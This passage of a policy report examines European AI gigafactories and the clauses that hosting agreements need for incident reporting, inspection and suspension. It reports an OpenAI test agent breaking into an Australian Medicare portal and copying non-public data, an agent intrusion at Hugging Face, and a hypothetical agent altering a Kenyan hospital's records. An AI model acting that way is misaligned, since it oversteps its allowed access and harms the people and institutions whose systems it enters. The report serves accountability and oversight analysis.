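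Governments could use this power for safety by refusing computing time to developers that won't test their models for dangerous abilities. The 2026 regulation has no such condition, yet it allows free computing time for European projects that develop open frontier models, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them. The AI Act normally requires tests of the largest models, but EuroHPC could go further by requiring projects that receive free time to undergo its own tests before they publish the weights.

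Public officials will see less of what happens at the gigafactories. A private consortium will run each site and serve its commercial customers, while governments will get an annual audit of how people used the EU's share of the computing time. The public body can block some foreign customers, but the regulation doesn't require the operator to tell it what the other customers are training.

A government that fully owns its compute is still subject to other countries' rules. JUPITER's chips are American, so the German centre would need a US licence to rent more than about 758 of them to a Chinese company. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure chips for the gigafactories, following the EU's trade deal with the United States. Stan (2026) makes the same objection about American chips in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*. The software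 that runs these chips comes largely from the same suppliers.

Supporters reply that a large joint buyer can get better terms than a small country buying alone. The regulation lets EuroHPC negotiate framework contracts for chips that all the consortia can use, and an order for 576,000 chips would be about 16 times what Washington allowed G42 to buy in November 2025. This argument is reasonable but limited, because Nvidia has more important customers. The whole gigafactory programme, at €30 billion over several years, costs about 5% of what the biggest US technology companies will spend on computing clusters in 2026 alone.

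Continuity is a better argument, because a government running an open-weight model on its own chips could keep its services going for years after a break with the supplier. A European open model trained on public machines would add to this protection, because its updates would not depend on a foreign developer. Van Lanschot warns of this danger, saying of the technology behind Europe's critical systems that "someone else can switch it off".

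### Cost, ageing and duplication

Public machines are expensive and go out of date quickly. LUMI, the shared supercomputer in Finland, opened in 2022 and was soon one of the three fastest in the world. Its GPUs together match the peak speed of only about 4,600 H100s at 16-bit precision, and Finland is already due to get a new AI machine. The gigafactory rules require public contracts to last at least five years, so the machines might have to justify their cost with chips several generations old, although old chips can still run smaller models and support research.

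Governments can reduce this risk by buying computing time, because the private owner then bears most of the loss as the chips age. That is a good financial reason for the way EuroHPC set up the gigafactories, but governments that buy time give up some of the control that made public ownership attractive.

Critics can also object that Europe is building too many sites. EuroHPC expects to spread the gigafactories over at least seven countries, partly because each government wants to benefit from the money it contributes. Splitting a training run across sites would be difficult, so seven medium-sized sites can't easily replace one huge one. If Europe wanted to train frontier models, it should put most of its chips in one or two places.

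Spreading the sites out makes more sense for inference than for training. It also helps Europe find enough electricity and protects it against an attack on any one site. Industry experts cited by Fakti think about 70% of demand is for running models and 30% for training, whereas the call asks for an even split. If they are right, the dispersed sites fit Europe's needs quite well, but the EU should stop describing them as a way to catch up in frontier training.

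Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, spent years telling governments that every country should produce its own AI, and Nvidia sells the chips that most of them would buy to do so. His advice could still be right. But a government that mainly wants a fallback for its own services, like the one for a million civil servants, needs roughly 1,000 to 10,000 chips. It could own these outright or share them with a few neighbours for a small part of the cost of a gigafactory.

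## What would an agreement need to say for governments to hold AI developers to account?

Few governments will own the machines that run the most powerful models, so most can influence those models only through agreements with the countries and companies that do. To hold a developer to account, an agreement would have to let officials find out what the developer is training or running, inspect it and stop it. The US–UK deal, the US–UAE arrangement, the Estonia–Luxembourg treaty and the EuroHPC rules each give officials a little of this power. Their published terms don't require developers to tell every affected government about an accident, and a case in Australia shows what can happen without that requirement.

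### How Australia learned of the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as an internal test, without the usual safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and texts that the government gave parliament:

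| Date | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and copies public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing billions of test and training runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, see the email in a daily check | 84 |
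| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. It blamed its delay on "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The government was also slow, because its systems had failed to detect the intrusion. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would ask why (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)).

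A duty to report within 72 hours of discovery would have made OpenAI send its email about 26 days earlier. It would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed, so an agreement also needs a duty to monitor agents while they work.

### Coverage, notice and a named regulator

An agreement has to define which AI work it covers. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for training would be convenient, because developers that sell in Europe already need to know whether they have reached it. But it would soon go out of date. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, cite research that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. After two years, or three halvings, a developer could match a 10²⁵ FLOP model with:

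10²⁵ ÷ 2³ = 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The governments should therefore review the number every year.

A training threshold also misses finished models, which need far less compute to run than to train. The agreement could cover any model that a safety institute has judged dangerous, however few chips it uses, and any agent that a developer connects to the internet. It would also need to cover internal tests, because the agents that broke into Medicare and Hugging Face were both being tested at the time.

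Developers should notify both governments before starting a large training run. The EU gives a developer two weeks to report that a model has met its threshold, but a cluster of 50,000 H100s can reach that threshold in under six days. A month's notice, including the site, the operator and the planned compute, would give a safety institute time to arrange tests.

Each government should also name one regulator with a contact who answers at any hour. Australia lost nine days because the warning went to an inbox that staff checked once a day, and offices were then slow to pass it on.

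### Inspection and access to models

An inspection clause should specify who may enter a data centre, how quickly, and what they may copy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a much stricter draft treaty, would at first give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. An ordinary hosting agreement could start with joint visits by both regulators at a day's notice. Joint visits would make it harder for the host to use an inspection as cover for stealing model weights. Inspectors can use power measurements to help tell training from inference, but they would need the developer's records to learn what a model can do.

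An agreement would need to give safety institutes the right to test covered models by a fixed date, before release or risky internal use. Without a deadline, a developer can take months to give access, as Anthropic did with the EU's cybersecurity agency. The institutes should send their results to both regulators, so that a host without its own testing staff can still act on them.

### Incidents and the power to suspend

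A developer should report a serious incident to both regulators, and to the government of any country where the incident did harm, within a day of discovering it. The first report can be incomplete. OpenAI's policy for publishing such incidents puts those that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. It is sensible to delay publication until the victim has fixed the weakness, but the developer should not delay telling the victim.

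The agreement should also require developers and operators to keep their logs for at least a year. A company that deleted logs after 60 days would have destroyed the evidence of the Medicare breach before Australia knew about it.

At least one government, the United States, already has the power to suspend a model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. Reports suggested that someone had found a way round the models' safeguards. Anthropic couldn't quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone, including businesses that used them through other companies' clouds. The department exempted some trusted partners two weeks later, and the more widely used model returned internationally on 1 July with tighter safeguards.

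Washington did this by letter to one company, although it had dropped its general licence requirement for model weights. The order stopped the models quickly, but it was far broader than necessary. The French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might disappear overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski want published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies for users who lose access.

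A better clause would let either regulator suspend one model or one customer for a few days on specified evidence, and require a written decision to extend the suspension. Both regulators need this power because the host state can act directly on machines in its territory, while the developer's home state can give the developer orders about copies of the model elsewhere.

### Security, customer data and termination

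The security clause should set a level on RAND's scale for each kind of model and let an auditor independent of the host inspect the site. Customers and other governments can't check whether a site meets "robust" standards that are unpublished, like those for the Abu Dhabi campus.

The agreement would also need to protect customers from the inspectors. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), warn that intrusive compute governance could infringe civil liberties. Inspectors could normally see how many chips a customer uses, for how long and with what software. To read users' conversations, they should need a court order or, in an emergency, a decision by both regulators.

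Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveys how arms-control and environmental treaties handle termination and finds that they mostly set out how a state can leave, without listing conditions that would end the treaty altogether. He recommends four months' notice for an agreement that caps training compute. The fastest frontier data centre build so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement started to catch up.

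A hosting agreement needs something more, because a developer could do a great deal of training during the notice period. In 120 days, 50,000 H100s working at about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second would perform:

2 × 10¹⁹ × 120 × 86,400 ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is about 20 times the EU threshold, so the duties should apply until the agreement's last day. The duties to keep logs and report incidents should continue afterwards for models trained under the agreement. The text also has to specify who gets the customer's data and the weights, and how soon the operator must delete its copies.

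### How four existing instruments compare

In this table, "unpublished" means that the governments have said that terms exist but kept the text secret.

| Clause | US–UK deal | US–UAE arrangement | Estonia–Luxembourg | EuroHPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered work and threshold | None | Lists approved companies; no workload threshold | Estonia's data and information systems; no threshold | Projects that apply for time; no safety threshold |
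| Notice of large training runs | None | None published | None | Applicants describe projects in advance |
| Named authorities | Testing institutes, without regulatory powers | BIS on the US side; a joint working group | One IT authority in each state | Governing board and host centre |
| Entry and inspection | None | Monitoring terms unpublished | Host may not enter without approval, except in emergencies | Public centre runs the machine; gigafactories get an annual audit of the EU's share |
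| Access for safety institutes | Institutes cooperate; no right to a model | None published | None | None required for computing time |
| Incident reporting | None | Unpublished "reporting requirements" | None | Only through the AI Act, for the largest models on the EU market |
| Security of weights | "Exploring" secure infrastructure | Unpublished | Physical protection equal to Luxembourg's own | Limits on moving critical assets; AI Act duties for the largest models |
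| Power to suspend a model | None | None published | None | Public centre can stop work; less control at gigafactories |
| Customer data | None | Unpublished, if any | Strong | EU data protection law |
| Termination | 180 days by default; nothing on data or models | G42's approval expires in April 2027 unless BIS renews it; rest unpublished | 24 months, then return of data | Gigafactory contracts last at least five years |

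EuroHPC comes closest to holding AI developers to account on its supercomputers, because a public centre runs each machine and can stop a job. It will lose much of that advantage at the privately run gigafactories. The Estonian treaty is strongest on customer data and termination, which are what a backup needs, but it gives Luxembourg almost no oversight.

The US–UAE arrangement is the hardest to judge. The July 2026 rule in the Federal Register states that it is consistent with the May 2025 framework but doesn't reproduce the framework's text. The secret terms may include strong inspection rights, but a Kenyan hospital or an Emirati journalist can't rely on those rights while they are unpublished.

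Some of these texts would be easy to extend. The US and UK governments can change their memorandum by written mutual decision. Under Article 9 of the *Agreement between the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Republic of Estonia* (Chambre des Députés, 2017), amendments take effect 30 days after both states finish their constitutional procedures. Governments could therefore add an incident-reporting clause to an existing text long before they complete a new treaty.

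### One incident under today's terms and under the fuller list

Suppose an American developer is testing an agent in Abu Dhabi, in a data centre that an American cloud company runs. While researching drug prices, the agent breaks into a Kenyan hospital's computers and alters some records.

The current published US–UAE terms don't require the developer to report the attack to the US, UAE or Kenyan government. National laws may add duties, and the EU's AI Act could require a report to the European Commission if the developer sells the model in Europe, though it is disputed whether the Act covers models still in testing. The Kenyan government would probably learn of the attack from the hospital, or from an email the developer sent to any address it could find.

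The developer has the record of what the agent did, and the cloud company has the network logs. Emirati police could seize the servers, and the FBI could get a warrant for data that the American companies control. Kenyan investigators would have to ask the Emirati or American government for help. The published terms don't require either company to preserve anything before an order arrives.

The developer could stop the agent at once if it noticed, and the cloud company could cut off the developer. The UAE could turn off the power to the hall, and the United States could send a letter like the one in June. Kenya could only block the traffic and disconnect the hospital.

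Under the fuller list, the developer would have to call both regulators and Kenya's cybersecurity agency within a day of discovering the attack. Both companies would have to freeze their logs immediately, and the regulators would pass on the parts that concern the hospital. Either regulator could suspend the agent while the rest of the data centre kept working. The American regulator could extend the suspension to any copies in Texas or Malaysia. Before the developer restarted the agent, a safety institute would test whether it would do the same again.

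This still depends on the developer noticing. If a criminal group were running an open-weight model on a few rented racks, there might be no developer to call, and the operator would have to identify the customer from its own records.

### Tying the clauses to chips and computing time

An agreement between governments doesn't by itself bind a company, so each government has to write its clauses into something the company needs. A host government can put them in planning and power permits. The United States can put them in chip licences, which already carry other conditions.

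Washington has used such conditions mostly to keep chips and computing power away from its rivals. The January 2025 Diffusion Rule offered chips to companies and countries that accepted "certain safety and security mitigations", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register caps total shipments of a chip to China and Macau at 50% of the amount sold for use in the United States, and requires the buyer to screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. Observer's *U.S. Approves Advanced Chip Sales to Middle East A.I. Giants* (2025) reports that the November 2025 approvals for G42 and Humain, in deals worth an estimated $1 billion, came with ongoing monitoring.

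Officials could use the same licences to require testing of large models. American companies would mostly be exempt in South-East Asia, because their purchases there don't need the new country licence. But the exemption requires them to report every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), and BIS could ask them to include large training runs in those reports.

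The June 2025 report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a shared export-control list, under which AI chips for listed countries would need a licence from an international authority. Owners would also register their chips, and where they are located, with a central regulator. The report warns that such a scheme looks difficult to protect from a member that later decides to break it.

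*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, from July 2025, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Members would not export large quantities of the best chips to any state that hadn't met the safeguards of a new international AI agency, which would play the role that the International Atomic Energy Agency plays for nuclear material. The paper also proposes an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies to develop frontier AI.

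The November 2025 draft on superintelligence is the strictest. Members would gather existing AI chips into monitored facilities and track new ones as factories made them. They would use export controls, sanctions and visa bans to put pressure on countries that stayed outside.

Finke argues that states accepted international nuclear inspections, an unprecedented intrusion at the time, because many of them believed nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. Governments that see AI mainly as a source of growth are unlikely to accept similar inspections. The nuclear comparison is also weaker for hosting agreements, which cover one site or partner and require much less.

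Woodward and Rogoyski want export packages of chips, cloud services and models to include enforceable guarantees of continued access for customers. A customer state could accept inspections and testing in return for a promise that the US government won't cut it off without notice. Governments that pool public computers can impose conditions more simply, because they can refuse computing time to a developer that won't allow tests.

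### Objections

Hosts have an incentive to compete by offering lighter rules, since developers can train elsewhere, and few governments regulate training on their own soil. But there is little evidence that safety rules drive developers away. The regulation that OpenAI blamed for pausing Stargate UK was largely about copyright, not safety. South-East Asian governments have recently been moving towards stricter rules, though Washington is threatening to penalise countries that tolerate evasion. A condition in every chip licence would also leave hosts less room to undercut each other.

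Another worry is that conditions will push buyers towards China. Woodward and Rogoyski think unexplained restrictions do this, but they have no figures on customers switching. They compare American AI with GPS, which the US could deny to other countries in a crisis. Europe and China therefore built their own systems, Galileo and BeiDou. Together with Russia's system, these cost tens of billions of dollars. AI chips are harder to replace, because China can't yet meet its own demand.

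Models are easier to replace than chips. In July 2026, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The best closed models succeeded in six or seven. A government that dislikes American conditions could download such a model and run it on a few racks of servers. Licence conditions on chips can shape what large developers do but can't stop customers from choosing Chinese models.

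The best-supported objection is that safety terms become trade leverage. When Washington paused the US–UK deal over trade, it suspended cooperation between AI testing institutes as well. Kirkwood also reports that Starmer's government almost cut the digital services tax in exchange for lower tariffs. The June 2026 exemptions for trusted partners show how a government could restore access to a model as a reward.

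Governments can reduce this risk by putting the safety clauses in a separate text with its own notice period and no link to a trade deal. They could also copy the Estonian treaty's binding arbitration. Neither step would stop a large country from threatening tariffs, but a country that used safety cooperation as a bargaining chip would have to break a promise, whereas today it can pause cooperation without breaking one.

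Agreements between two states also leave out other affected countries. The Medicare breach is direct evidence of this, since Australia depended on an American company to decide when to write to it. A duty to warn any affected country would place little burden on the two signatories, but it wouldn't give that country a say over the rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites the concern that countries without AI compute have few prospects of using it to influence AI, and notes that others suspect compute governance of protecting American dominance. Letting other states join later, with the same rights to incident reports and test results, would partly address both concerns.
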